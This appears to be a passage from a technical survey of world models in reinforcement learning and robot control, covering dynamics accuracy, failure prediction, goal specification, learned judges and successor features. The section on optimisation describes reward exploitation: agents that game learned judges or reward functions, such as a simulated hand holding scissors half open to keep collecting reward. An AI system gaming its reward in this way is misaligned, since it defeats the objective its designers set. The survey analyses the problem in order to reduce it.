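If an agent facing a new reward discarded its outdated prior, its search would rely on the model's least reliable predictions. Exploration before the task is given should reduce this problem, because it broadens both the prior and the model's training data.

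### Whether robot models respond to a change of action

The closest equivalent for a robot arm comes from Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* They took released TD-MPC2 agents for two Meta-World tasks, pushing a cube to a goal and inserting a peg into a box. They retrained only the dynamics, using 100,000 interactions each time, and kept every other part fixed. They then changed one action slightly and compared the predicted change in the outcome, $\hat\Delta$, with the true change, $\Delta$:

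$$\frac{\lVert\hat\Delta-\Delta\rVert}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

If a stronger push moves the cube 2 cm further and the model predicts 1 cm, the error is 0.5. A model that ignores the action scores 1. The measure compares differences, so always placing the cube slightly too far left doesn't add to the error.

Dynamics models trained on expert behaviour predicted the state about as well as those trained on the same kind of behaviour with random noise added to the actions. But the models trained with noise were about 16% more accurate at predicting the effect of a changed action in the pushing task, and about 48% more accurate in the peg task. An ordinary test of prediction error would not have shown this difference. Training on movements spread evenly over the workspace gave the worst results on both measures, probably because 100,000 interactions were too few to cover it well. Gaggar and colleagues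 leave open whether predicting the effects of changed actions more accurately improves planning.

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a much larger video world model, with 350 million parameters and a design similar to the fourth version of Dreamer, on 200 simulated tasks and held out ten for testing. One test measures how much the model's error rises when it receives actions from the wrong recording. They count actions as ignored if the rise is below 10%, and on the unseen tasks it was only 12%. Sampling the training tasks equally, instead of favouring those with long recordings, raised the figure to 29%. After further training that included 50 recordings of random actions for each new task, the wrong actions raised the error by 100%.

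Some models predict a robot arm's movement much better than its effect on objects. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, compared five pretrained robot video models with a baseline that predicts no motion by copying the first frame. They used simulated grasps, in many of which the object slipped or tipped over. The best model's error in predicting object motion was only 10.4% below the baseline's, and two models did worse than the baseline. But three of the five, all from Nvidia's Cosmos3 family, predicted the gripper's motion with errors 22–38% below the baseline's.

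Training one Cosmos3 model on simulated successes and failures, with extra losses that focus on objects and contact, cut its object-motion error by 28.2% overall and by 35.0% for objects that this training hadn't included. However, the error fell more on ordinary clips (37%) than on clips involving failure (21%), so part of the gain probably came from adapting to the simulator. The same training raised another model's object-motion error by 21%. A controlled comparison by Zhao and colleagues gives better evidence that failures themselves are useful. Adding examples in which the gripper closed without securing the object cut the error on such contacts by 18.0%.

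### Predictions of success for actions that fail

Planning requires predicting which actions will fail, but robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) altered successful action sequences so that they should fail, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object too early. They then checked whether 12 model configurations predicted the failure. Some of these models received written instructions instead of motor commands, so their instructions described the failure.

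DreamDojo is a robot world model pretrained on human videos. After further training on mostly successful robot data, its 2-billion-parameter version's task-completion score for normal actions rose from 14 to 92 out of 100, but its score for correctly predicting failure fell from 48.7 to 23.1. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 12.8 on failures both before and after this training. The smaller version's drop may look worse than it was, because a model that rarely shows success even for good actions has fewer chances to show false success. The scores also come from automated judges, which agreed with human annotators in more than 85% of cases.

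Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, executed each altered sequence to check whether it failed, instead of relying on a judge. They tested Cosmos Policy, which predicts actions, future images and the value of the outcome, on LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The model gave 79% of the 484 failing sequences a value above 0.5. Its values barely distinguished failing sequences from successful ones, averaging 0.601 for failures and 0.603 for successes.

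A short argument shows how training permits this. Suppose the data contains only one action for each situation $x$, given by a policy $\pi(x)$. For any predictor $f(x,a)$ that uses the action, define another that ignores it:

$$h(x)=f(x,\pi(x))$$

A model that uses the action and one that ignores it give identical predictions on all the training data, so they have the same training loss. For example, if the arm always grips the block firmly, "the block rises" fits the data as well as "the block rises if the grip is firm". This explains why demonstrations alone may not prevent a trained network from ignoring actions, though it doesn't prove that the network will ignore them. It is also consistent with Gaggar and colleagues' finding that adding noise to expert actions helps.

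Xu and colleagues retrained the model with altered sequences, both those that failed and those that still succeeded. The share of failing sequences that the model valued above 0.5 fell to 30%. The probability that it valued a successful sequence above a failing one rose from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 74%. The retrained model also wrongly predicted failure more often, for 38% of successful sequences, compared with 31% for a model given the same amount of further training on the original data.

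The type of failure also mattered. Failures made by altering demonstrations produced a gap of 0.124 between the average values of successful and failing sequences, while the same number of failures from the robot's own policy produced a gap of only 0.014. An altered demonstration matches the original up to the change, which may help the model learn which action caused the failure, but the two sets also differed in the kinds and timing of failures. In tests with a physical Franka arm moving a cup, a similar repair to a video model reduced the number of failing sequences with success-like predictions from 27 to 10 out of 30.

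### What the internal state retains

Accurate dynamics don't help if the internal state omits what the new reward depends on. Anand and colleagues checked for such omissions by decoding MuZero's internal states into images. For plain MuZero, they trained a separate decoder without letting it influence the agent, so the images could show only what the agent had already stored. They compared these images with those from a MuZero agent trained with a reconstruction loss throughout, using two Procgen games, Chaser and Climber.

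In Chaser, plain MuZero's internal state contained the character's precise position at the current step, but the decoder could no longer recover it five predicted steps ahead. The position therefore seems to have been lost in the dynamics, not in the encoder. The agent trained with reconstruction kept track of the character over several steps and generally preserved more detail about characters and enemies.

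Value equivalence alone doesn't explain this loss of detail, because the character's position clearly affects the reward. Anand and colleagues suggest that in complex environments, even the parts of the dynamics that matter for the task may be hard to learn from rewards alone. Their evidence is a handful of example images, though. They also trained plain MuZero's decoder on average pixel error, which gives little weight to a small character, whereas their reconstruction loss also penalised the largest pixel error. Some of the missing detail could therefore be due to the decoder.

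Seo, Hafner and colleagues (2022) found in *Masked World Models for Visual Control* that predicting one task's reward can improve the internal state for another task. Their agent first trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild the image from a random quarter of its intermediate features and to predict the reward. A Dreamer-style dynamics model then learns to predict the compressed features.

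Small networks were trained to estimate the simulator's state values from the features of an autoencoder that had been trained on Meta-World's pushing task and then frozen. Their estimates were more accurate when the autoencoder had also learned to predict the reward, both for pushing and for the unseen task of picking up the block and placing it elsewhere. In a separate test, agents used the frozen autoencoder to learn three new tasks: pick-and-place, pushing the block back and opening a drawer. They did about as well as agents that trained their own autoencoder from scratch, or better.

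These findings are compatible because Anand and colleagues' plain MuZero had no reconstruction loss, while Seo and colleagues added reward prediction to a reconstruction loss. Reconstruction trains the network to retain the whole scene, but a small block covers few pixels and contributes little to the loss. Predicting a reward that depends on the block's position trains the network to encode that position precisely, and pick-and-place needs the same information.

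Predicting an old reward should therefore help when the new task depends on the same details, and do little harm when another loss preserves the other details. It is risky when the new task needs details that neither loss preserves. The pushing experiments don't test that case, because Seo and colleagues compared autoencoders with and without reward prediction only on pushing and pick-and-place, which use the same block. They tested a frozen autoencoder on the drawer task, but compared it only with training from scratch, so reconstruction alone might explain that result.

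### Replacing the encoder with a general vision network

If training tasks make an encoder too narrow, one alternative is a vision network trained on millions of varied images. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested this with DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. It placed frozen vision networks, including CLIP and DINOv2, in front of the agents' encoders and trained a single linear layer to connect them. The ten tasks came from three collections, including DMControl and ManiSkill2. In the simpler tasks, the agents trained with about 80% of the available colours and sizes and were then tested on the rest.

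Encoders trained from scratch performed best on average under these unfamiliar visual conditions, better even than frozen autoencoders trained on images from the tasks themselves. The rewards stayed the same, so this result concerns procedural generalisation. A general vision network might still help when the reward changes.

The proposed explanation is that general vision networks don't organise their features around reward. Across encoders, agents with larger errors in predicting reward tended to perform worse, with a correlation of −0.66. For errors in predicting the next internal state, the correlation was −0.22, which could easily be due to chance. But the researchers measured these errors on a single task, swinging up a pendulum, and compared them with performance on other tasks. Errors in predicting the internal state are also hard to compare between encoders, because an encoder that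 discards most of the scene leaves less to predict.

Hansen and Wang's results give a reason to keep trying general-purpose encoders, the best of which reconstructed unseen tasks far better than their model's own encoder and decoder. The model's own pair reconstructed familiar tasks very well, scoring 38.3 decibels, but scored only 17.3 on unseen ones. The best general-purpose alternative scored about 36.5 on both. Given an unfamiliar maze, the model's own pair could reproduce the agent and goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from training. A planner that used this image would plan a route through walls that are really there. Hansen and Wang compared only the reconstructed images, so it isn't clear whether a general-purpose encoder would also improve planning.

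### Better predictions without better control

Measuring an error can show one way an agent might fail, but not how many of its failures the error causes. Researchers could find that out by replacing the faulty part with a perfect one. When He and colleagues did this by giving MuZero's search the true dynamics, they tested only the original rewards. In the robot studies, which offer weaker evidence, some models' predictions improved but their task performance didn't.

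Cosmos Policy completed 98.4% of the LIBERO-Goal tasks even though its value estimates barely distinguished success from failure. It can act without comparing predicted outcomes, so the defect did little harm on familiar tasks. It would matter more to a planner that had to choose between unfamiliar actions. But when Xu and colleagues used the repaired model to choose the best of several candidate actions, they found no clear benefit.

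Repair could also make control worse. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, one version of the repair raised the model's score for distinguishing between successful and failed attempts from 63% to 84%, where guessing would score 50%, but its success at opening a drawer fell from 28 out of 30 attempts to 25. With another version, it succeeded only 17 times. The network also learns to predict actions, so training on failures may have taught it some bad movements. When Xu and colleagues excluded the failed actions from that part of the training, the second version's successes rose only to 20.

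The best evidence on unseen tasks comes from Hansen and Wang, who measured prediction and planning together. They adapted their model with 50 recordings per task from different sources. The table shows how much better its predicted videos were than repeating the last frame, and how well it then performed when planning.

| Source of new recordings | Prediction quality compared with repeating the last frame | Task score (0 to 1) |
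|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 dB | 0.276 |
| Random actions | +2.7 dB | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | +3.0 dB | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 dB | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 dB | 0.362 |

Acting at random scored 0.118, so even the unadapted model helped somewhat with planning, although it predicted much worse than a still image. Training on recordings of random actions improved its predictions by about 15 decibels, but its task score fell slightly, which could be chance because the scores come from only three episodes per task. Training on expert recordings gave almost the same prediction quality as random ones but a much higher score.

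Hansen and Wang's explanation matches the theory that planning depends on the model's accuracy in the states the task leads to, rather than its average accuracy over whole recordings. Random actions may also produce too little reward for the model to learn the new task's reward function. If so, the remaining failures would come from the model not having learned the reward, and more accurate video prediction wouldn't fix them.

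## Methods that give a world model a new objective at test time

A world model predicts the result of an action, but not whether that result is desirable. To plan for a new task, the agent also needs an objective that it can compare with these predictions. It can infer the objective from the rewards it receives, or a person can supply it as a goal image, a formula or an instruction. A value function or policy prior learned on old tasks may still steer the agent towards them, so some methods also train a new policy inside the world model.

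### Inferring the task from rewards

Ying and colleagues followed their theorems on task identification with an algorithm, Task Aware Dreamer (TAD). Like Dreamer, it summarises the episode so far in a memory $h_t$, but TAD's memory also takes in past rewards. An extra output uses the memory and the internal state $s_t$ to predict which training task $M$ the agent is doing. At each step of a recorded episode, training tries to maximise

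$$\ln p(o_t\mid h_t,s_t)+\ln p(r_t\mid h_t,s_t)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s_t\mid h_t,o_t)\,\|\,p(s_t\mid h_t)\big)+\ln p(M\mid h_t,s_t)$$

The first two terms favour accurate predictions of the observation $o_t$ and the reward $r_t$. The third penalises the difference between the state the model predicted and the state it infers after receiving the observation. Dreamer already has versions of these three terms. The last term is new and pushes the model to retain information that distinguishes one task from another.

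The weights stay fixed at test time. The agent acts, receives rewards and updates its memory, which should gradually come to reflect the task. Ying and colleagues prove that an agent loses less reward as its history narrows down the tasks it could be facing.

They tested this on three families of simulated tasks, with four training tasks and two unseen ones in each. The table gives average returns.

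| Task family | Dreamer, training | Dreamer, unseen | TAD, training | TAD, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah running at a target speed | 250 | 3 | 952 | 877 |
| Pendulum held at a target angle | 92 | 80 | 345 | 133 |
| Two-legged walker moving at a target speed | 198 | 10 | 241 | 157 |

The cheetah results suggest that an agent without task identification runs at one of the four training speeds whatever the task. The maximum score per episode is 1,000, so such an agent would average about 250 on the training tasks and zero on the unseen ones. Dreamer's scores fit this pattern almost exactly. The evidence from the walker is weaker, because TAD's score on unseen tasks varied widely between its three training runs.

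Simply feeding past rewards to Dreamer also helped it tell tasks apart. But TAD outperformed a version of Dreamer that received an explicit task label, so the task-prediction loss seems to help with more than identifying the task.

All of these unseen tasks change a target within a familiar kind of reward, so the agent may be able to interpolate between training targets. In a larger test with 100 training speeds and 30 unseen ones, TAD did about equally well on both. Lying down after training only on running speeds would be much harder, because none of the training tasks resembles it. Ying and colleagues tested TAD on walking and lying down, but they had trained it on both tasks.

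TAD also needs rewards that arrive early enough to reveal the task, as the theory section explained.

### Showing the agent a picture of the goal

A goal image avoids this wait. The user supplies a picture of the finished task, and the planner searches for actions that make the scene resemble it. *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues, 2026) describes two prominent models that support such planning. DINO-WM predicts how features from the vision network DINOv2 will change, and V-JEPA 2-AC predicts its internal summaries of future images from the robot's actions.

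Their experiments use DUET-DINO, a variant of V-JEPA 2-AC with one camera beside the robot and another on its wrist. The planner works as follows:

1. Encode the goal image as an internal state $z_{\text{goal}}$.
2. Sample candidate actions and predict the internal state $\hat z(a)$ that each action $a$ leads to.
3. Rank the actions by the distance $\lVert \hat z(a)-z_{\text{goal}}\rVert$, where smaller is better.
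4. Sample again around the best actions, then execute the average of the resulting distribution.
5. Take new images and repeat.

The score uses no reward predictor, value function or policy prior, so no part of it can carry over from an old task. The user doesn't need to write a reward function either.

The main drawback is the amount of computation required. A planner that tests N candidates over H steps in K rounds makes N × H × K predictions before every action. For Newt's planner, this is 512 × 3 × 6 = 9,216, which is manageable because its model has 20 million parameters and a compact internal state. DUET-DINO's predictor has roughly 640 million parameters and produces 196 vectors for each camera view. Suliga and colleagues' planner looked only one step ahead, yet each control step took about 28 seconds on a single consumer graphics card.

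Planning only one step ahead also makes the planner greedy. Suppose the goal image shows a closed drawer and an empty table, but there is a block on the table. Opening the drawer to put the block away makes the scene look less like the goal, so a greedy planner won't do it. A longer horizon could solve this problem but would require more computation.

In Suliga and colleagues' main task, a robot pushed a box to a target position without turning it too far. The unmodified model succeeded in 85.3% of simulated attempts and 86.7% of attempts on a physical Franka arm. When a hidden weight moved the box's centre of mass, success fell to 0% in both settings. When a cloth under half of the track changed the friction, the physical robot succeeded in 3.3% of attempts. Both changes left the goal as clear as before but caused the model to predict the box's movement incorrectly.

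Small correction networks, trained on three episodes with the altered box or track, raised the physical robot's success rate to 90% with the hidden weight and 100% with the cloth. These experiments changed the dynamics but kept the objective fixed, so they show that goal-image planning depends on accurate dynamics. They do not test how well it handles new kinds of objective.

### What a goal image can't express

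A planner that scores only the resemblance between the final state and a picture gives the same score to any two plans that end in the same state. This rules out several common kinds of instruction:

- Manner: "push the block slowly" and "push the block quickly" can have the same final image.
- Things to avoid along the way: "without touching the cup" can't affect the score if the cup ends up where it started.
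- Continuing activities: no single picture distinguishes stirring a pot from holding a spoon in it.
- Hidden facts: a block inside a closed drawer may look the same as a block that has fallen behind the table.
- Alternatives: "put the block on any shelf" allows several final scenes, but a picture has to choose one.

A goal image can also specify too much. If the user's picture happens to show the cup on the left, the robot may try to move the cup as well as the block. A sequence of pictures can specify intermediate stages, but it would add more unwanted details, and it can't express "slowly" unless the timing of the pictures counts.

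### Writing the objective as a formula

Temporal logic can express many of these objectives directly. It adds terms such as "eventually" and "always" to ordinary logic, so "put the block on the spot without touching the cup" becomes "eventually the block is on the spot, and always the arm is not touching the cup". "Slowly" becomes "always the speed is below this limit", if the model includes speed as a variable.

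*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) uses such formulas for planning. An encoder converts the first image into a list of named concepts, each with an estimated degree of truth between 0 and 1. In a grid world, the concepts are whether each square contains the agent, a wall or lava. Handwritten rules then predict how the concepts change after each action. The planner starts with random action sequences and repeatedly adjusts them to increase the goal formula's degree of truth.

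One version of this logic makes the calculation simple. "Eventually" takes the highest degree of truth over the plan, "always" takes the lowest, and "and" takes the lower of its two parts. For a four-step plan, the score might look like this:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block is on the spot | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Eventually: 0.9 |
| Arm is not touching the cup | 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 | Always: 0.3 |

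The plan scores 0.3 because the arm probably touches the cup in the second step. A detour that kept every value in the lower row above 0.8 would score much higher, even if it ended in the same place.

The same encoder works for a new formula that uses the same concepts. Andreoni and colleagues tested their method on a sliding puzzle and a two-room level, where the agent must avoid lava and press a button to open a door. They also tested it on two altered levels, one with three times as much lava and one whose door opened and closed at every step. They report more robust planning than with a purely neural model on both the familiar and the altered levels. But their research questions were about new layouts and dynamics, not new kinds of goal.

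This approach requires a lot of human knowledge. Someone must write complete rules for how the world changes, and the agent learns only to recognise the concepts. The experiments also assume that the world is deterministic and fully observable. Writing such rules for a gripper's contact with a block would be much harder than writing them for an agent moving between squares.

### Tying rewards to a few named variables

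Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, avoid the handwritten dynamics. They keep Dreamer's learned world model but replace its reward predictor. The new one first estimates a few named properties of the state, such as the agent's position, and then applies an explicit reward function to them. If $s$ is a possible setting of the named properties and $z,h$ is Dreamer's internal state, the probability of a reward $r$ is

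$$p(r\mid z,h)=\sum_s p(r\mid s)\,p(s\mid z,h)$$

The model learns $p(s\mid z,h)$, and the user writes $p(r\mid s)$. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 only at column 4, row 7, and the model estimates the two coordinates separately. If the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to column 4 and 0.8 to row 7, the predicted probability of the reward is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The user can change the task by replacing $p(r\mid s)$, without changing anything the model has learned.

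Tamassia and colleagues can then find new behaviour either by searching for action sequences that score well under the new reward function or by training a new actor and critic on imagined experience. Neither method requires further interaction with the environment or the relabelling of stored experience that Plan2Explore requires.

This method addresses dropped information more directly than a goal image does. In the theory section's drawer example, making the block's position a named property and labeling it in the training data would train the model to keep that information. However, someone would have to list the position before training, even though no current task needed it. If the list left out the block's weight, the agent would fail at a later task that depended on weight.

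The names also have to mean what the user thinks they mean. If the only training signal is the old reward, the model can learn properties that predict that reward correctly but don't match the real coordinates. Tamassia and colleagues therefore compare models with labels for every state, labels for some states and no labels. With partial labelling, a model trained on only a few labelled positions may assign every unfamiliar position to one of them. If the user then puts a reward at that position, the planner will count rewards in places that have none. To reduce this problem, Tamassia and colleagues add a term that discourages overconfident guesses.

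The study trained on a single task and tested adaptation to new reward functions over the same properties. It reports better generalisation than purely neural methods. Its navigation examples move the goal to another position. Whether this counts as a new kind of reward is debatable, since the task is still to reach a position.

### Using a language model to write the reward

In *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a language model, rather than a person, writes the reward function as computer code, with guidance on which variables matter. The paper's "reward world model" is a causal graph that links possible parts of a reward function, such as an object's position or the force of a contact, to success at the task. Despite its name, it doesn't predict the results of actions.

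To build the graph, they took reward components from existing reward-writing systems, gave them random weights, and trained simulated robots on the resulting rewards. They recorded how the weights affected success and how the physical variables changed at each step, then estimated which components causally contribute to success. For a new task, the language model receives the graph, a task description and a list of available variables. It leaves out components with no causal path to success and writes a reward function in one pass.

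The causal graph came from 14 tasks with a simulated dexterous hand. On six other tasks with the same hand, agents trained on the generated rewards succeeded 85% of the time on average. When the language model had to guess the causal graph instead, the average fell to 9%. Yang and colleagues then used a graph built from all 20 hand tasks to generate rewards for robot arms in another simulator.

| Task in ManiSkill2 | Success rate |
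|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 0.64 |
| Open a cabinet door | 0.89 |
| Turn a tap | 0.80 |

These tasks are new to the language model that writes the reward functions, but the results provide little evidence about how world models transfer. The system generates 16 candidate reward functions at a time, and Yang and colleagues call the method zero-shot because the language model doesn't revise its reward function after seeing how well it works. The agents still learn each task by reinforcement learning, and none of them plans with a pretrained dynamics model.

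The method could still help a planner that has accurate dynamics but no reward function. The planner can evaluate the generated reward code if the world model predicts the variables in it. Yang and colleagues tested their rewards on 25 successful and 25 failed recordings of each of three tasks on a physical robot. On average, the rewards ranked the success above the failure in 96.5% of pairs, compared with 53.9% for a language model without the graph. This is good evidence that the rewards distinguish success from failure in human-operated recordings, but it is harder to give useful scores to every strange action a planner might consider.

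### Letting a learned judge score imagined outcomes

Another option is to train a network to judge success. *RoboScape-R* (Tang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) uses two video models. The first takes an instruction and an image of the starting scene, and generates a video of the task through to its end to produce a goal image. The second predicts the results of the robot's actions. The robot's policy receives a reward when the scene predicted by the second model resembles the goal image, plus a bonus when that model predicts that the task is finished. The user therefore supplies only the instruction and the starting image.

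Tang and colleagues trained the models on four simulated tasks in 64 of 80 scenes, which combined different objects, containers and tables. They then used reinforcement learning to improve a robot policy inside the action model, and compared it with the same kind of policy trained in the ordinary simulator with handwritten rewards. The table shows success in unfamiliar scenes for policies that began as OpenVLA, a pretrained vision-language-action model.

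| Task | Simulator with handwritten reward | World model with learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place | 54.5% | 84.1% |
| Push | 93.0% | 97.5% |
| Pull | 39.6% | 85.8% |
| Move to a target | 41.5% | 82.1% |

The objects and combinations were unfamiliar, but the four tasks were the same as in training. The policy trained in the world model could also practise in several scenes, while the other policy practised in one. Much of the first policy's lead may therefore come from the greater variety of scenes rather than a better reward. In familiar scenes, the two methods performed almost equally well.

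The imagined videos also limit the tasks, because they remain stable for only about 300 frames, or 12 seconds at the 25 frames per second used in training. Tang and colleagues say this is too short for folding clothes.

A generated goal image has the same limits as a photograph. Even if the instruction includes "slowly", that detail may be lost when the text model turns the instruction into a final scene. A judge that evaluated the whole imagined video could in principle use the word, but only if it had learned what "slowly" looks like.

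### How optimisation exploits a judge's mistakes

A judge that is accurate on ordinary attempts can still mislead a planner when successes are rare. Suppose it passes every success and 5% of failures. If the robot succeeds half the time, about 95% of the attempts that pass are real successes. On a difficult new task where only 1% of attempts succeed, 1,000 imagined attempts contain 10 successes and 990 failures. The judge passes all 10 successes and about 50 failures, so more than 80% of the attempts it passes are failures.

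Searching over more candidate plans makes this worse. If the judge wrongly passes 5% of failing plans and its errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of 100 failing plans is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99%. The planner then chooses a plan that fails. Reinforcement learning can do more damage because it can train the policy to trigger the same error repeatedly.

Yang and colleagues describe a task where a robot hand has to open a pair of scissors. A reward for how far the scissors were open led the agent to hold them slightly open and keep collecting reward without finishing. They found similar exploitation in 10.4% of the reward functions from Eureka, a system in which a language model repeatedly revises its rewards. A policy can also exploit errors in the world model, as one did in Yin and colleagues' experiments. Wang and colleagues point out that a learned simulator can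 be good enough to rank existing policies but unsafe to optimise them in.

In *WMPO*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to judge success, using eight-frame clips from the robot's own successful and failed attempts. They label clips from the middle of successful attempts as failures, so that competent movement alone isn't classified as success. They also simulate each attempt to the end in the world model, because a short fragment may look promising without leading to success. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of its approvals that are correct with the share of successes it finds, was above 0.95.

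This is a strong result for the tasks the judge was trained on, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that it effectively reduces reward exploitation. But the result doesn't show that the judge would work for a new objective or for the unusual behaviour that further optimisation might produce. Their rule also accepts a whole attempt if any one clip scores highly enough. An attempt of 100 frames contains 93 overlapping clips, so a judge that is rarely wrong about a single clip could be wrong much more often about the whole attempt.

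### Training a new policy inside the model

In *PWM*, Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues (2025) show how quickly an agent can learn a new policy inside a pretrained model. They first train a TD-MPC2 world model on recordings from many tasks, then train a new actor and critic for each task on 16-step imagined trajectories.

PWM trains its actor with gradients passed backwards through the world model. These gradients measure how a small change in each action would affect the dynamics and therefore the total predicted reward, so training can improve the actions without sampling many alternatives. Training one policy takes 9.3 minutes on a single graphics card, or about 12 hours for all 80 tasks, but each trained policy then acts without planning. PWM earned up to 27% more reward than TD-MPC2.

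An accurate model doesn't always give the most useful gradients. Georgiev and colleagues illustrate this with a ball thrown towards a wall. A tiny change in angle can decide whether the ball clears the top, so the distance it travels jumps suddenly.

| Model of the throw | Prediction error | Shortfall from the best throw |
|---|---|---|
| Exact equation | 0 | 16.85 |
| Ordinary network | 0.71 | 16.05 |
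| Smoother network | 1.13 | 3.47 |

The smoother network has the largest prediction error but leads to the best throw, because its gradients don't get stuck at the jump. This is another reason that reducing prediction error doesn't reliably improve control.

PWM avoids outdated policies and value functions by training new ones, but its multitask experiments test those policies on the same 80 tasks used to pretrain the world model. The model has already learned each task's reward and been trained on recordings of agents practising it. Georgiev and colleagues therefore show that extracting a policy is fast, but they don't show that the model contains the information needed to learn a policy for an unfamiliar reward. For a new reward, the user would also have to replace the pretrained reward predictor. Plan2Explore's experiments come closer to testing whether a world model contains enough information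 for unfamiliar rewards.

Zhu and colleagues' method, WMPO, improves an existing robot policy that has learned each task from 300 demonstrations. They used this policy to collect real attempts in the simulator, fine-tuned a video world model on those attempts, and then trained the policy inside the model with their learned judge. With 128 real attempts per task, average success on four tasks rose from 33.6% to 47.1%. With 1,280, it reached 57.6%, compared with 42.4% for the best alternative that used the same number.

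The policy's own attempts provide examples of failure, which the demonstrations lack. The policy also learned to correct some errors, for example by lifting a misaligned part and trying again.

Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues tests procedural generalisation, although they describe it as generalisation to "novel tasks". Its three tests kept the original objective but varied the position of a peg, replaced the table's background, or changed the texture of a base. Even on these tests, average success improved only modestly, from 23.7% for the starting policy to 29.6%.

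*DexWAC* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains the policy, world model, reward predictor and critic together in one network. The world model predicts the scene at the end of each 16-action sequence without generating the frames in between. One prediction takes 0.21 seconds, compared with 4.4 seconds for Ctrl-World, an earlier video model. Evaluating 100 candidate sequences one after another would therefore take 21 seconds instead of more than seven minutes.

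Liu and colleagues trained DexWAC on 800 demonstrations of eight simulated tasks, then adapted its world model and critic with 400 of the policy's own attempts. Without further improvement, the policy succeeded 65.5% of the time. Choosing the best of eight proposed action sequences raised this to 66.6%, and reinforcement learning on imagined experience raised it to 67.75%. These gains are about as large as the variation between evaluation runs, so they could be due to chance.

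On RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 two-armed tasks, choosing the best of four sequences raised average success from 88.1% to 90.2%. Liu and colleagues used this procedure only on tasks where the original policy scored below 85%, and kept the original scores for the rest. If they selected those tasks using the same evaluation that produced the 88.1% average, some of the gain could come from unlucky low scores rising on a second attempt.

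A new instruction could in principle describe a new objective for DexWAC, but the reward predictor and critic would have to interpret it correctly. They have been tested only on tasks from the training set, and Newt's difficulty with a single unfamiliar noun suggests that unfamiliar kinds of task would be a serious obstacle.

Even PWM's nine minutes per policy would be too slow for a robot whose objective changes from one minute to the next. Successor features instead prepare an agent for many rewards in advance.

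### Requirements and tests compared

The table lists the failure causes that each method is designed to reduce, but only some of the experiments measure whether the method reduces them.

| Method | What the user must supply | Failure cause it addresses | Rewards of a new kind in the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Aware Dreamer, by Ying and colleagues | Frequent rewards while the agent acts | Unknown reward | No, only new speeds, angles and directions |
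| Goal-image planning, as used by Suliga and colleagues | A picture of the finished task | Unknown reward; outdated values and priors | No, only changed physics |
| Temporal-logic planning, by Andreoni and colleagues | Named concepts, complete rules of the world and a goal formula | Unknown reward; dropped information; outdated values and priors | No, only new layouts and dynamics |
| Rewards over named variables, by Tamassia and colleagues | A list of variables before training, usually some labels, and a new reward function | Unknown reward; dropped information; outdated values and priors | Partly: new reward functions over the same variables |
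| Causal Reward World Models, by Yang and colleagues | A task description, available variables and a simulator for training | Unknown reward | Yes, but agents learned each task by reinforcement learning, without a pretrained dynamics model |
| RoboScape-R, by Tang and colleagues | An instruction and a starting image | Unknown reward | No, only new scenes and objects |
| PWM, by Georgiev and colleagues | Recordings of the task with rewards | Outdated values and priors | No |
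| WMPO, by Zhu and colleagues | Demonstrations and real attempts marked as successes or failures | Wrong predictions | No, only new positions, backgrounds and textures |
| DexWAC, by Liu and colleagues | Demonstrations and real attempts marked as successes or failures | Wrong predictions | No |

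## Methods that precompute behaviour for many rewards

Planning and retraining both happen after a new reward arrives. An agent can instead do most of the computation in advance, by learning how to act for a family of rewards before it has a task. When it receives a new reward, it then only has to select one of the behaviours it has learned. Researchers call such an agent a behavioural foundation model. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) defines zero-shot reinforcement learning strictly enough to exclude both fine-tuning and planning at test time.

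These agents predict how much of something they will encounter in total if they follow a particular policy from now on, rather than predicting the future one step at a time. This avoids chaining many short predictions together, but each prediction holds only for the policy it was made for.

### Values as weighted sums of features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start from rewards that are weighted sums of measurable features. If $\phi$ lists the features of a step and $w$ lists their weights, the reward is $\phi^\top w$. The weights are the same at every step, so they can move outside the sum that defines the value of a policy π:

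$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}^\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi_t^\top w\right]=\mathbb{E}^\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi_t\right]^\top w=\psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

The vector $\psi^\pi$ contains the successor features, the expected discounted total of each feature under π. It doesn't depend on the weights, so an agent that has learned it can evaluate π for any new $w$ with one multiplication. The agent can learn $\psi^\pi$ as it would learn a value function, with features in place of rewards:

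$$\psi^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\phi+\gamma\,\psi^\pi(s',\pi(s'))\right]$$

Suppose a robot-arm task has two features, how far the drawer is open and how high the block is, each between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a policy that opens the drawer has successor features of about (100, 0), and one that lifts the block has about (0, 100), ignoring the first few steps. If a new task gives a reward of 0.3 per step for an open drawer and 0.7 for a raised block, the two policies have values of about 30 and 70.

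When the agent has examples of the new reward instead of its weights, it finds them by regression on a set of labelled steps $D$:

$$w_r=\arg\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\left(r-\phi^\top w\right)^2\right]$$

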